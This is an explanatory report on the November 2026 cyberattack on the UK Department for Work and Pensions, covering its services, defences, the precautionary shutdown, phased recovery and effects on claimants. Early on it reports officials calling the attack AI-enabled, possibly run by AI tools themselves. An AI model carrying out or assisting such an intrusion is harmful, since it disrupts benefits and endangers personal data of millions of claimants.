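# The November 2026 cyberattack on the UK Department for Work and Pensions

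## The department, its online services and its cyber defences before the attack

On the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Britain's state pension and most of its benefits, detected an attack on its computer systems and took many of its public online services offline. The government says the attack was deliberate and AI-enabled. However, Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that it has named no suspect and has not explained whether AI tools helped human hackers or ran the attack themselves. The DWP continued to pay pensions and benefits. By 3 December, claimants could again reach their accounts for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age on low incomes, but Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*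 that access might be intermittent at first.

### What the DWP pays, and to whom

The DWP spends more than any other British government department. Gareth Davies heads the National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament. His *Report by the Comptroller and Auditor General* (Davies, 2026) put the DWP's spending in 2025-26 at £319.8 billion, 97% of it on benefits and the State Pension. That comes to roughly £1.2 billion for every working day of the year.

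The National Audit Office's *Department for Work & Pensions Overview 2024-25* (2025) breaks down the total for the year before, which was £298.0 billion. The State Pension cost £137.4 billion and Universal Credit £66.3 billion. Another £25.9 billion went on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit for people whose long-term illness or disability affects their daily life or mobility. Running the department, including its nearly 89,000 full-time equivalent staff and its computers, cost £7.3 billion.

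The auditors counted 24.0 million people in Great Britain receiving a pension or benefit in February 2025, up from 20.2 million six years earlier. Pensioners are by far the largest group, with 13.2 million people on the State Pension in August 2025, according to the department's February 2026 benefit statistics (DWP, 2026). One person can receive several benefits, so the figures for individual benefits add up to more than the total number of people.

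News reports of the attack gave the number of Universal Credit claimants as 8.4 million. *Universal Credit statistics, 29 April 2013 to 8 January 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for January 2026, ten months before the attack, and this was a million more than a year earlier. The figure covers only Great Britain, since Northern Ireland runs its own benefits. It counts people, but Universal Credit is paid to households, so a couple makes a joint claim and normally receives one payment a month. According to *Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026*, 3.3 million households, or 47% of those on Universal Credit, had money deducted from their award in May 2026, which implies a total of about 7 million households.

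The other number in the press, 2.5 million payments a day, is harder to check. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) attributes it to the DWP, but the site's staff produced that article with AI tools from reports by the BBC, the Guardian and others. The department's headline statistics count people and claims, not payments, so they can't be used to confirm it. The State Pension is normally paid every four weeks. If each of the DWP's 24 million recipients got one payment in that time, the department would make about 1.2 million payments per working day. To reach 2.5 million, recipients would have to average about two payments every four weeks. That is possible, because many people draw more than one benefit and the department sends part of some awards to landlords and creditors, but the number is best treated as a rough one.

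### What claimants do online, and why payments can carry on without it

Universal Credit operates largely through a website. People apply there, and the DWP normally checks their identity there too. Carter (2026), in *Universal Credit Website Back Online*, reported that this check was still unavailable when the site returned on 2 December. Once a claim is open, the claimant has an online account with a journal, a running record in which claimants report changes and exchange messages with staff. Staff also use it to give instructions. For example, when the Public Accounts Committee questioned the DWP's leaders on 29 October 2025, the MP Anna Dixon described a deaf constituent whom staff kept asking, through the journal, to telephone them (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

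Most employees on Universal Credit don't need to report their wages. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, sends the DWP payroll data every month, and the DWP's system uses it to calculate awards automatically. Self-employed people have no payroll record, so they must report their own income and expenses every month. Claimants must also report changes to their rent, address or health, or if a partner moves in.

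Other benefits have moved online at different speeds, and staff still process some on paper. The DWP (2025) said in its annual report for 2024-25 that 85% of State Pension applications in January 2025 were made online. Attendance Allowance, which helps people over pension age who need care because of a disability, now has an online application in place of a 32-page form. By the time of the October hearing, half a million people had used a new "customer account" to download a letter proving that they receive a benefit.

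People who cannot or will not use the website can phone the DWP, which answered 42.9 million calls in 2024-25, up from 36.7 million the year before. They can also visit one of 646 jobcentres, which have computers for public use, though these do not help when the website itself is down.

A regular payment does not depend on the website on the day it is made. The DWP already holds the details of the award and the claimant's bank account, and HMRC supplies employees' earnings. The department's system calculates the amount and sends the instruction to the banks without the claimant logging in. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, said after the attack that the DWP clears payments several days in advance, as Inquisitr reported, so it had already sent the money due on the Friday.

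The department had also decided before the attack what to protect first. Helen Wylie, its chief digital and information officer, told the Public Accounts Committee that its continuity plan puts making payments ahead of services such as advice. Sir Peter Schofield, then the permanent secretary (the department's most senior civil servant), cited as the precedent the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when 100,000 people claimed Universal Credit on some days. The DWP suspended some of its controls to process those claims. The National Audit Office concluded that this gave people in need prompt support but led to more fraud and error.

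Payments are independent of the website only while awards stay the same. New claims, rent increases and self-employed people's monthly figures normally enter the system through the website, so the longer it is down, the more awards are based on out-of-date information. An intruder in the website might also be able to reach the payment system if the two are on connected networks.

### Who defends the systems

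The DWP is responsible for its own computers, even when outside agencies help. Schofield told the committee that on cyber security "it starts with me". The director general for finance oversees security on the permanent secretary's behalf, and an audit and risk committee oversees that work. Wylie's digital and transformation group, which had about 8,000 people at the time of the hearing, builds and runs the services.

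Two job advertisements suggest how the work is divided at lower levels. The *Senior Cyber Security Risk Manager* works in a team within DWP Digital, the department's technology arm, that identifies and helps to address risks in its digital services. The *Enterprise Security Risk Analyst* works in a separate team that assesses risks across the whole department, including its staff, buildings and suppliers, and briefs the executive team on them.

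The DWP measures itself against outside standards. Its *Information security policy* follows the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of outcomes that a well-defended organisation should be able to demonstrate, and GovAssure, a scheme in which independent reviewers check departments' most critical systems against that framework. Since 2021 the department has also run a security programme based on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Schofield said he met the team every quarter to compare its progress on each element.

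The DWP had a security incident response framework, which guided staff through the first steps of responding to an attack, within a wider plan for crises of any kind. It kept copies of these plans outside its own IT systems so that managers could still read them if everything went offline. The permanent secretary was responsible for deciding whether to trigger them. Executives had rehearsed in tabletop exercises, talking through an imagined attack and deciding what they would do.

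Two national bodies joined the response in November 2026. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK's national authority on cyber security and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In a serious incident, its specialists advise the victim and help to establish what an intruder did, but they don't take over the victim's systems. They can also compare the traces with those of other attacks they have seen. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) coordinates the response between departments. This matters because an attacker who finds a way into one department may try the same method on others. On 27 November the prime minister's office said it had no evidence that a "malicious actor" had targeted other departments, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026).

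In a notice published on the morning of 27 November, the DWP (2026) said it was working with both bodies to investigate and to restore services, but it did not say what each was doing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has overall responsibility for government cyber security. In June 2025 it took over the Government Cyber Directorate, the team in charge of this work, from the Cabinet Office.

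### Weaknesses on record before the attack

Auditors, ministers and the DWP's own managers had all described serious weaknesses in government computer systems before November 2026. No one has shown that any of these weaknesses caused the attack. In its statement of 28 November, the DWP described an attempt to gain unauthorised access to its systems, which could have involved a stolen password or an old system that nobody had repaired.

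The broadest warning was the Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026, in which the government called the cyber risk to the public sector "critically high", as Martin (2026) recalled in *British government takes services offline following 'cyber incident'* the day after the attack. The government also admitted that its long-standing approach had been flawed and that it could not meet an earlier target of securing every government organisation against known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. This was a significant admission because the target covered only attacks that defenders already understood. DSIT backed the plan with £210 million and set up a Government Cyber Unit, but replacing old systems takes years, and the plan was only ten months old when the attack came.

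The National Audit Office found in 2025 that the size, variety and age of the government's computer systems made them hard to defend, and that departments had not met their responsibilities for improving their own resilience or that of the bodies they oversee. Departments blamed shortages of money and skilled staff. The auditors also found that departments' most senior boards often had no digital leader or cyber expert.

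That last criticism does not fit the DWP well, since Wylie sat on its executive team and its lead non-executive director had overhauled the digital systems of Lloyds bank. The finding about age is more relevant. Wylie told the Public Accounts Committee that about 56% of the DWP's 488 applications, or about 270, carried "tech debt", meaning they had become risky or costly to keep, for instance because the supplier had stopped supporting them or few people still had the skills to maintain them. The department scores each system on such points and adds up the scores. It planned to deal with the 36 most critical cases in 2025-26 and to cut the total score by 58% by the end of 2028-29, starting with the big systems and leaving niche ones, such as the one for sharing pensions on divorce, until late. On that timetable, the work was due to continue for more than two years after the attack.

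How much the old software affected security is debatable. Wylie argued that tech debt did not in itself weaken the DWP's defences, because the department had built layers of protection around its systems. This is a reasonable engineering argument, since an intruder has to reach a weak system to exploit it, but it depends entirely on the layers holding. Schofield agreed that the department could protect old systems this way, but added that nobody can update the underlying code if nobody understands it. Such a system would be hard to defend if an intruder did get through.

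The DWP's formal risk assessment was less reassuring than Wylie's answer. Its annual report for 2024-25 listed eight principal risks, and the National Audit Office reproduced the ratings as they stood on 31 March 2025, twenty months before the attack. Cyber and data threats were rated "high", with no change in the trend. The department warned that attackers inside or outside it could exploit known flaws to interrupt services or cause data loss, and it called the repair of legacy systems "necessary to eliminate failure". Half of the eight risks were rated high, including a worsening economy, so the rating is weak evidence about any particular attack, but it does show that the DWP's leaders had identified the right danger. Asked whether they feared the loss of personal data or the disruption of services more, Wylie said both.

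At the end of the October 2025 hearing, the committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said he felt a lot more reassured on some of his questions. In the weeks before the attack, the DWP's permanent secretary again drew attention to the department's old computer systems, according to a Daily Mail report that Inquisitr cites.

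## Taking the services offline and bringing them back

At 8:11am on Friday 27 November, the DWP published a notice on the government's website saying that it had found a "cyber incident affecting our systems" and had taken some online services offline as a precaution. This is the earliest official statement with a time on it, and the shutdown must have begun before then. The department did not say when it first noticed the incident, when it took the services offline, or which services they were. News organisations reported these details over the next few days, but their accounts did not all agree.

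### When the attack came to light

Most accounts put the first detection on Thursday 26 November. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News gave it as Thursday night. Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a dated summary of coverage by several dozen news outlets, traces this to the department's Saturday statement, which, as reported in the press, said that it had detected the incident late on Thursday. The charity Citizens Advice also dates the attack to Thursday in its guidance for claimants, *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack*.

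Faisal (2026) reports in *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* that the DWP took its systems offline on Thursday after seeing suspicious activity "the previous evening", which would be Wednesday 25 November. Faisal cites no official for this, and it is most likely a mistake. The department found something one evening and had shut services down by the next morning, so dating the shutdown to Thursday instead of Friday would also move the discovery back a day, to Wednesday.

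Accounts of the shutdown differ by a day as well. ThreatRoundup's *UK's Benefits Department Pulls Online Services After Cyber Incident* (2026), which summarises Martin's first report on the attack, dates the shutdown to Friday. So does KBY Technologies' *DWP Cyber Incident*, which cites the trade publication Insurance Business as saying that nearly all the online services went down that day. Martin wrote on 1 December only that the shutdown followed "the incident on Thursday". These accounts may not conflict. If staff spotted the activity late on Thursday and the notice went out at 8:11 the next morning, they disconnected the services overnight, perhaps starting before midnight. Most claimants would have first seen an error message on Friday.

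One official document does use the Friday date. Andrew Snowden, a Conservative MP, asked what "the cyber incident of Friday 27 November 2026" had cost, and Lilian Greenwood's written answer for the DWP on 3 December referred to "the cyber incident on Friday" (UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)). She was addressing the cost and repeated the date in the question, so her answer is weak evidence against a Thursday detection.

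The difference of a day affects how quickly the department appears to have reacted. On the Wednesday version, the DWP may have left its services connected for most of a day after the first warning, while on the Thursday version the delay was a night at most. Neither date shows when the attackers first got in or first tried to, and intruders often spend days or weeks in a network before anybody notices them. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, allowed for this when he described to MPs the activity seen "when the attack became apparent", as Martin reported. The DWP has not published a date for the start of the attack.

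### From "cyber incident" to confirmed attack

On Friday, officials avoided the word "attack". "Incident" is the usual neutral term, and it covers faulty software updates and employee mistakes as well as break-ins. Pat McFadden called it "a serious cyber incident" and said he could not yet say more about the cause, according to Inquisitr. Downing Street did not rule out a hack. David Knott, a former chief technology officer for the UK government, told the BBC's *Newsnight* he had a "strong suspicion" that it was an attack, according to Semblen.

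Knott's guess was reasonable given what the department had already disclosed. An organisation whose website has simply broken doesn't normally take a range of services offline on purpose and call in the national cyber security agency. But the DWP had grounds to wait, because odd network behaviour can come from a badly configured program or a security test that nobody told the monitoring team about, and investigators need time to rule out such causes.

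On Saturday 28 November, the department confirmed that it had experienced "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" and said that its staff and outside specialists were still investigating, ABC News reported. It disclosed nothing about the source. By Monday, McFadden had told the House of Commons that the attack was deliberate and malicious, and he and Burnham had both added the claim about AI tools.

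The word "attempt" is ambiguous. In ordinary speech it suggests that the attackers failed, and McKeon (2026), in *Cyber attacks could become more frequent, minister warns after DWP incident*, called it "an attempted hack". The word is less conclusive in law, because the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 is to make a computer do something with the intention of getting unauthorised access, whether or not the person gets in. A department could use this phrase to confirm a crime without revealing how far the criminals got.

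On 7 December Greenwood told another MP, Ann Davies, in a written answer published by UK Parliament, that the department had identified suspicious activity "within our systems". This fits less well with a failed attempt than the earlier official account did. Activity within a system usually means that someone has got past the outer defences, but it could also mean repeated failed logins, which a server records internally even though the person making them stays outside. The DWP hasn't explained which it was, and the difference affects how likely it is that anyone copied claimants' data.

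Downing Street also said on the Friday that it had no evidence of attacks on other departments. This was less than a day after the DWP first detected the attack, when the investigation had barely started. To check other departments, investigators must first learn what traces the attackers left at the DWP and then search for the same traces elsewhere. The statement cannot have covered the whole year, because in July 2026 someone had gained unauthorised access to a digital service at the Department for Education, which closed two of its websites as a precaution, according to the department's *Data security incident information* (2026). By Sunday 29 November, McKeon reported, a senior minister was warning that government services could face further attacks.

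### Why the department disconnected its services

Greenwood gave the fullest official explanation in her answer of 7 December. She wrote that the DWP "followed well-rehearsed plans" for such incidents when it took the affected services offline to protect the public and reduce any risk to personal data (UK Parliament). This is consistent with what the department's leaders had told MPs a year earlier about their incident plans and tabletop exercises. It is the department's own account of its decision, and no outside body has yet published a view on it.

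Attackers usually start by getting into one machine, for example with a stolen password or through a flaw in a website. That machine often holds little of value, so they look for an account with more privileges and use it to reach machines that hold more. They can then copy data, alter it, or encrypt it and demand a ransom. They normally need an outside connection throughout, both to send instructions and to carry data away.

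Taking a service off the internet cuts that connection. The attackers can no longer get in through the website, and if they were also sending commands through it, they lose control of any software they have planted. Data they have not yet taken stays where it is. Other attackers who hear about the weakness can't exploit it either, which is a real danger once an incident is in the news.

Disconnecting services doesn't remove the intruders' software, undo changes they have made or recover data they have already copied. Closing the public website also leaves open any second way in, such as a supplier's connection or a staff member's laptop. A malicious program that can act without instructions may keep spreading inside the network, so defenders often cut the links between internal systems as well as the link to the outside. The DWP has confirmed only that it took services offline, and has not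 said which internal links it cut, if any.

There is a case for waiting before disconnecting the services. While the intruders think they are unnoticed, investigators can watch which accounts and machines they use, then close all their routes in at once. A sudden disconnection alerts the intruders that they have been detected. If it closes only some of their routes, they may switch to another, destroy the evidence, or start doing damage while they still can. Switching machines off, rather than disconnecting them from the network, can also wipe their memory, where some attack tools leave their only trace.

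For a department like the DWP, the argument for acting quickly is still strong. Disconnecting over a false alarm leaves millions of people without a website for some hours or days, but staying connected during a real intrusion may let attackers steal some of those people's bank details and medical histories, which no later action can recover. Regular payments run without the website, so closing it did not immediately stop anyone's income, an advantage that many victims of cyberattacks lack.

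That advantage shrinks with every day the website stays down. Self-employed claimants report their monthly earnings on different dates. If these dates are spread evenly, roughly a fifth of these claimants would be due to report during a six-day outage, and the department would have to collect their figures some other way. New claims also pile up, and the outage was not entirely reversible for them either. Citizens Advice told people that they could ask for most claims to be backdated once the system returned, but not claims for Personal Independence Payment, Disability Living Allowance or Attendance Allowance, which they would have to make by phone instead.

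Greenwood told Snowden on 3 December that the DWP had not estimated what the incident had cost it, and that the immediate priority was to restore services as quickly as possible "when safe to do so" (UK Parliament).

### Damage from the attack and disruption from the precaution

All the disruption that the government has confirmed resulted from the department's own decision to take the services offline. In her answer to Davies, Greenwood wrote that the department had taken them offline and that "as a result" self-employed claimants could not submit their earnings online (UK Parliament). She did not attribute any of the disruption to sabotage. The DWP has not reported that the attackers deleted or encrypted anything, and ThreatRoundup noted on 27 November that no group had claimed the incident and that there was no claim of ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files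 until it pays.

Other British organisations have publicly drawn the same distinction. When Cambridge University Press had a cyber security incident in the summer of 2026, it blamed the disruption on the "additional measures" it had taken in response, which included taking some systems offline (Cambridge University Press' *Protecting our systems* (2026)). This explanation is often true, and it is more comfortable for an organisation to announce than damage, but an outsider who sees only an error message can't tell whether the attack or the response caused it.

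The breadth of the shutdown is weak evidence that much of it was precautionary. It covered benefits with very different users and histories, from Universal Credit to Attendance Allowance, as well as a service for reporting deaths. Intruders seem unlikely to have broken into each of these separately by Thursday night. More probably, the services share something, such as a login system or a hosting network, and the department either found the attackers there or could not rule it out. Greenwood's phrase "the affected services" fits both possibilities.

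The length of the outage is harder to interpret. A service that has only been disconnected can in principle be restored within minutes. The DWP took most of a week to restore its most important service, and could have been either carefully checking intact systems or repairing damaged ones. The department has described the work as a "recovery", a word that security teams use for both.

### Why the services could not simply be switched on again

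On Monday 30 November, with the websites still down, McFadden told the Commons that restoring them was "a highly complex task" and that "we must take time to get it right", Carter reported. He gave no date for their return. The main difficulty is that if a website comes back with the intruders' route still open, they could try again, now knowing that the defenders are looking for them.

To avoid this, investigators normally have to reconstruct what happened before anyone restores anything. They search server records of logins and connections and try to list every machine and account the intruders touched. Then they close the original way in, remove any software the intruders left behind, and replace passwords and the digital keys that systems use to identify themselves to one another. An attacker who has stolen a valid key can return without exploiting a flaw. Replacing the keys can be difficult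 in a large organisation, where thousands of programs may depend on keys that must be changed in the right order.

If investigators can't trust a machine, they rebuild it or restore it from a backup. A backup made after the break-in may contain the intruders' software, so they need to know when the break-in began, which is one reason the unpublished start date matters. The department's older systems may have slowed the work, since code that nobody understands is hard to check for tampering, but no one has shown that they did.

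None of these steps can prove that the intruders are gone, so the people in charge have to decide when they are confident enough to restore a service. The longer it has been offline, the stronger the pressure on them to decide. They can limit the risk by bringing services back one at a time and watching each for signs of trouble before starting the next. According to Carter, the DWP said it was doing something like this, calling the process a "careful and phased recovery".

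A few months earlier, the Department for Education had also brought services back in phases after an attack, though these were only two fairly minor websites. It learned on Monday 27 July of an attack on its Customer Help Portal and on the website of the Turing Scheme, which funds placements abroad for students. By 5 August the help portal was working normally, while the department continued "investigation and remediation work" on the Turing website. Sixteen days after the department learned of the attack, both were running, but it was still holding back the Turing enquiry form for additional testing. Universal Credit returned faster, in under a week, although the DWP had far more people to put on the job and a much more urgent reason to restore the service.

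### What came back, and when

Kelly (2026) reported in *DWP cyber attack* that Universal Credit, pensions and applications for Personal Independence Payment were all inaccessible on Friday morning, and that the DWP had still given no date for restoring its websites. Several services were down on Saturday, and McKeon described the pension and benefit systems as still offline on Sunday. On Tuesday 1 December, Martin reported no change, and the government still would not say when the services would return.

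Universal Credit came back on Wednesday 2 December. Press reports put the outage at six days, counting from Thursday. The website was probably down for somewhat less than six full days, since the department detected the attack late on the Thursday and Carter was reporting the site's return by early afternoon, London time, on the Wednesday. The outage covered three full working days and a weekend.

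The services were only partly restored. The department warned that access might be intermittent at first but gave no technical reason. Many people were probably trying to log in after nearly a week, and an operator bringing a system back cautiously may also limit how many can use it at once. More seriously, people could start a claim on the website, but the online identity check was still missing, so staff had to examine new claimants' documents by phone or in person at a jobcentre, as Carter reported.

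The department has not explained this gap. The identity check may run on a separate system that was later in the queue for restoration. The DWP also had reason to be careful with it, because it handles documents such as passports and is used to decide who is accepted as a genuine claimant. An attacker who could tamper with it might create false claims or take over real ones. The delay does not show that the attackers had got into it.

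The department probably restored Universal Credit first because each extra day offline created more work and more risk of wrong payments there than in any other benefit. It called the Universal Credit website "a key service used by millions of people". Claimants have to use their accounts month after month, while someone already drawing the State Pension can go for years without logging in.

The table below gives the dates for each service. Citizens Advice published the longest list of affected services. After Universal Credit returned, it revised its guidance and warned that the other benefit and pension systems "might not be available straight away", but did not give the status of each one. Semblen's summary lists pensions and Personal Independence Payment as still offline on 2 December.

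| Online service | Who uses it | Went offline | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit accounts and claims | Working-age people on low incomes | By the morning of 27 November | Back on 2 December, with intermittent access at first |
| Universal Credit identity-document checks | People making a new claim | No separate date | Unavailable on 2 December; staff checked documents by phone or in person |
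| State Pension | People over pension age | By the morning of 27 November | Offline on 2 December |
| Personal Independence Payment (PIP) | People with a long-term illness or disability | By the morning of 27 November | Offline on 2 December |
| Pension Credit | Pensioners on low incomes | No separate date | Possibly unavailable after 2 December |
| New style Jobseeker's Allowance (JSA) | Unemployed people who have paid enough National Insurance | No separate date | Possibly unavailable after 2 December |
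| New style Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) | People too ill to work who have paid enough National Insurance | No separate date | Possibly unavailable after 2 December |
| Disability Living Allowance | Mainly families of disabled children | No separate date | Possibly unavailable after 2 December |
| Attendance Allowance | People over pension age who need care | No separate date | Possibly unavailable after 2 December |
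| Carer's Allowance | People who spend much of the week caring for someone | No separate date | Possibly unavailable after 2 December |
| Tell Us Once | People reporting a death to several public bodies at once | By 27 November | Still affected after 2 December |
| Internal staff systems | DWP employees | Not mentioned in the DWP's notice or answers to MPs | Not mentioned in the DWP's notice or answers to MPs |

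Losing Tell Us Once was awkward because its users need a reference number that expires. Citizens Advice told bereaved people to keep trying the website and to ask the registrar for a new number if theirs expired.

The largest gap in this chronology is the status of the department's internal systems. The notice of 27 November and Greenwood's answers were about online services for the public. Greenwood's answers do suggest that staff could still do at least part of their work. While the website was down, case managers telephoned self-employed claimants, or saw them at jobcentres, to get the earnings figures needed to process their payments "as usual" (UK Parliament). Someone had to enter those figures into a working system before the payments fell due. That system may have been running throughout, or staff may have written the figures down and entered them once it returned.

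On Thursday 3 December, Peters reported that some services were still not back. On 7 December, Greenwood confirmed that self-employed people could again submit their earnings online. Davies had asked only about the self-employed, so Greenwood's silence on pensions, disability benefits and the identity checks is little evidence of whether those services had returned by then.

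## Paying and supporting claimants while the services were down

The DWP said throughout the outage that it was paying regular benefits and pensions as normal. This was probably true of the great majority of payments, but the department has not released figures to confirm it, and some claimants said their money was late or missing. Claimants were most at risk if they had to do something that week before the DWP could pay them, such as make a new claim or report a month's earnings. The department used phone calls and jobcentre visits instead for these claimants.

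### Payments to existing claimants

The DWP said in a notice on the morning of 27 November that regular payments "are not affected and will be paid as normal". It made this forecast within hours of finding the attack. On 1 December the Liberal Democrat MP Steve Darling asked how many payments people had missed on each day since the attack, broken down by type. Sir Stephen Timms answered for the department on 7 December. According to the record published by UK Parliament, he gave no number and repeated the sentence from the notice word for word. He did not say that nobody had missed a payment, or that the department was unable to count missed payments.

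The word "regular" most naturally describes the automatic payments on an existing award. It does not obviously cover the first payment on a new claim, an advance, or a payment that staff have to work out or release by hand.

On 28 November Inquisitr, citing BBC News, said that some claimants had reported delayed payments and that the DWP was "understood to believe" the attack had not caused the delays. Journalists normally use that phrase when an official has briefed them but doesn't want to be quoted. Two days later the Guardian also mentioned missed or delayed payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents. Neither summary gives the number of people who complained or the benefits they were on.

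Some payments go wrong every week because a claimant has changed bank accounts or a member of staff has made a mistake. The DWP makes about 2.5 million payments a day, so if one in 10,000 failed, 250 people a day would have a genuine complaint even without an attack. During the outage, those people could easily have blamed the attack, and journalists were asking for their stories. A few complaints are therefore weak evidence that the attack delayed anyone's money.

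Pat McFadden's explanation that the DWP clears payments several days ahead fits how it pays most people. It uses Bacs, a transfer system that takes three working days from instruction to arrival. Money due on Friday 27 November had to enter the system by Wednesday, and money due on Monday by Thursday. The attack came to light late on Thursday, so the payments due on both days were probably safe.

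The argument is weaker for payments due from Tuesday 1 December onwards. Unless the DWP works further ahead than Bacs requires, staff had to send the instructions for them after the shutdown. Inquisitr reported that the department restored its internal systems on Friday, "allowing officials to begin working again", which suggests that many had been unable to work earlier that day. The DWP's notice and its answers to MPs do not mention any lost working time.

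According to Inquisitr, DWP insiders told the Guardian that there could be a backlog of tens of thousands of manual payments. Staff would have to process them over the weekend because the money was due early the following week. This is the most specific public warning about payments, and the timing fits the Bacs timetable. However, it was a prediction, and the department has not said whether staff cleared the backlog in time.

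If 30,000 manual payments had arrived late, it would barely have shown in the department's totals, because they would have made up just over 1% of one day's payments. The 2.5 million daily payments are worth about £1.3 billion, according to Bureau of AI, or £520 each on average. The DWP could have truthfully said that nearly everybody had been paid while 30,000 people were still waiting. Comparing the daily count that Darling asked for with the same days in an ordinary month would show whether this happened.

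### What claimants did instead of using the website

Citizens Advice told people who wanted to claim Universal Credit to try every day and write down when they had tried, so that they could ask for an earlier start date once the website returned. Its guidance does not mention claiming by phone. The DWP takes phone claims from people who cannot use the internet, but it has not said whether it accepted them from everyone during the outage.

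People who already had an award and needed to report a change had to call the DWP. Citizens Advice told them to record what they had said, whom they had spoken to and when. This was sensible because the date of a report can affect how much someone receives. Universal Credit runs in monthly assessment periods, and an increase normally counts for a whole period only if the claimant reports the change before the period ends. Suppose a claimant's rent went up on 20 November and her period ended on the 29th. If she had planned to report the increase on the weekend of the 28th, the outage would have made her miss the deadline, and she could lose a month of extra help with her rent. The DWP can accept a late report if there was a good reason for the delay, and a note of a failed phone call would help her show that there was.

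The department took more initiative with self-employed claimants, asking them to bring their monthly figures to the jobcentre or having a case manager, who handles the payment side of a claim, call them. In her written answer of 7 December, published by UK Parliament, Lilian Greenwood did not say how many people staff had reached or whether anyone was paid late because staff had not reached them in time.

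Reporting by phone or at a jobcentre was a reasonable substitute, but it took more work. A claimant can enter a month's figures online alone in a few minutes, at any hour. Over the phone, a case manager has to reach the claimant when they are free to talk and have their receipts to hand, and then record the figures. A self-employed person may lose half a day's work by visiting a jobcentre.

Some Jobcentre appointments did not go ahead. Sarah Merritt, a 23-year-old graduate, told the Guardian that hers was cancelled because of the outage. She found out only when she arrived, and said she had walked "there and back in the rain for no reason", Inquisitr reported. Staff normally tell Universal Credit claimants about changes to appointments through the online journal, which neither staff nor claimants could use. Staff would have had to text or phone each claimant instead, when the phone lines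 were busiest.

Bereaved families had the fewest options. While Tell Us Once was down, they could only keep trying it or contact each public body separately, including the DWP. If a family waited for the website, the department might go on paying a pension into the dead person's account, and the family would later have to return the money.

### Backdating and sanctions

The DWP and Citizens Advice described two main protections for people who could not claim or meet a requirement on time. Claimants could ask the department to backdate most new claims to the day they first tried to apply, and it would not sanction anyone for a failure that the attack had caused.

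The Universal Credit regulations already let the DWP backdate a claim by up to a month if its computer system was not working and the person could not reasonably have claimed sooner. The department knows when its website was down, but an offline website does not record who tried to use it, so people needed to keep notes of their attempts. People can backdate a State Pension claim by up to a year, and a Pension Credit or Carer's Allowance claim by up to three months, without having to show that the website had failed. A week's outage should not have reduced what those claimants were entitled to, although they would have waited longer for the money.

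PIP, Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance have no such rule. Entitlement normally starts on the day someone claims, or on the day they phone to ask for a form if they send it back in time. The argument for not changing this during the outage was that the phone lines were still open, so people could claim on the day they wanted to, but that was true only if their calls were answered.

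A sanction is a cut in benefit for failing, without good reason, to do something the DWP requires, such as attending an appointment. For a single Universal Credit claimant aged 25 or over, it can remove about £14 a day, the whole of the basic allowance. On 29 November, Peters (2026) reported in *Benefit and pension services offline after DWP cyber attack* that the DWP had promised not to sanction claimants who missed appointments because of the attack. According to Inquisitr, the promise also covered people who could not update their circumstances. By 3 December, Peters reported, the department was saying more broadly that nobody would lose money for what they could not do while the service was down.

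The promise applied only if the attack was the cause. Someone who knew about a jobcentre appointment that was still going ahead, and missed it, could not necessarily blame the website. The cause would often be hard to establish, because a claimant who said they had forgotten the time, and that the appointment was listed in the journal, might well be telling the truth. The DWP has not said what evidence it would ask for.

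Sanctions that the department had already processed stayed in force. The two mildest kinds last at least until the claimant does what they originally failed to do, so the outage could have lengthened a sanction if that task had to be done online. The promise of 3 December seems to cover such cases, but staff would have had to correct the end dates.

Neither protection stopped debts from building up. A claimant who started better-paid freelance work, or whose partner moved in, might have received too much while the DWP was working from old information. The department can recover Universal Credit overpayments even when the claimant was not at fault, so it may deduct money from some people's later payments.

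### Two people who first tried to claim on 27 November

Two imaginary claimants illustrate the difference between the backdating rules. A single woman of 30, with no earnings and no help with rent, tries to claim Universal Credit on Friday 27 November. A disabled man tries to claim PIP by phone on the same day. Both keep trying until they succeed on Wednesday 2 December.

The woman's basic allowance is £424.90 a month at the DWP's 2026-27 rates. The department agrees to her request to backdate her claim. Her first assessment period runs from 27 November to 26 December, and her payment is due a week after it ends, on Saturday 2 January. The DWP pays early when the date falls on a weekend or a bank holiday, so she should have the money on Thursday 31 December. Without backdating, her period would run from 2 December to 1 January, and she would wait until Friday 8 January.

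Her first payment is £424.90 in both cases, but with the earlier start, it and every later payment arrive about five days sooner. At £13.97 a day, those five days are worth about £70 over the life of her claim. Backdating restores this money, but she still has the normal wait of about five weeks before her first payment. The National Audit Office (2020) noted that this delay, often called "the five-week wait", had drawn significant scrutiny from MPs and charities.

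She also has to prove her identity. Carter reported that the online identity check was still down on 2 December, so she must do this by phone or at a jobcentre. Her entitlement still starts on the same date, but if she can't get an appointment before the end of December, her payment will probably be late. She can ask for an advance on her first payment, which the DWP recovers from later ones, but staff normally need to confirm her identity before they pay that too.

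The man loses five days of PIP because his claim starts on 2 December, when someone takes his call, and he cannot ask for an earlier date. The amount he loses depends on which parts of PIP he qualifies for. One part is for daily living and the other is for getting around, and each has a standard and an enhanced rate.

| PIP award | Weekly rate, 2026-27 | Loss over five days |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mobility only | £30.30 | £21.64 |
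| Standard daily living only | £76.70 | £54.79 |
| Enhanced daily living only | £114.60 | £81.86 |
| Enhanced daily living and mobility | £194.60 | £139.00 |

If he had not got through until Monday 7 December, he would have lost twice as much. He may not realise he has lost anything, because the DWP often takes months to decide a PIP claim and he will then see only a start date in a letter. Citizens Advice told people in his position to write down when they called and how long they waited. Those notes don't entitle him to backdating, but they would support a complaint. The DWP can make discretionary payments to people who lose money through its mistakes, but it might argue that an unanswered call during a cyberattack is not its mistake.

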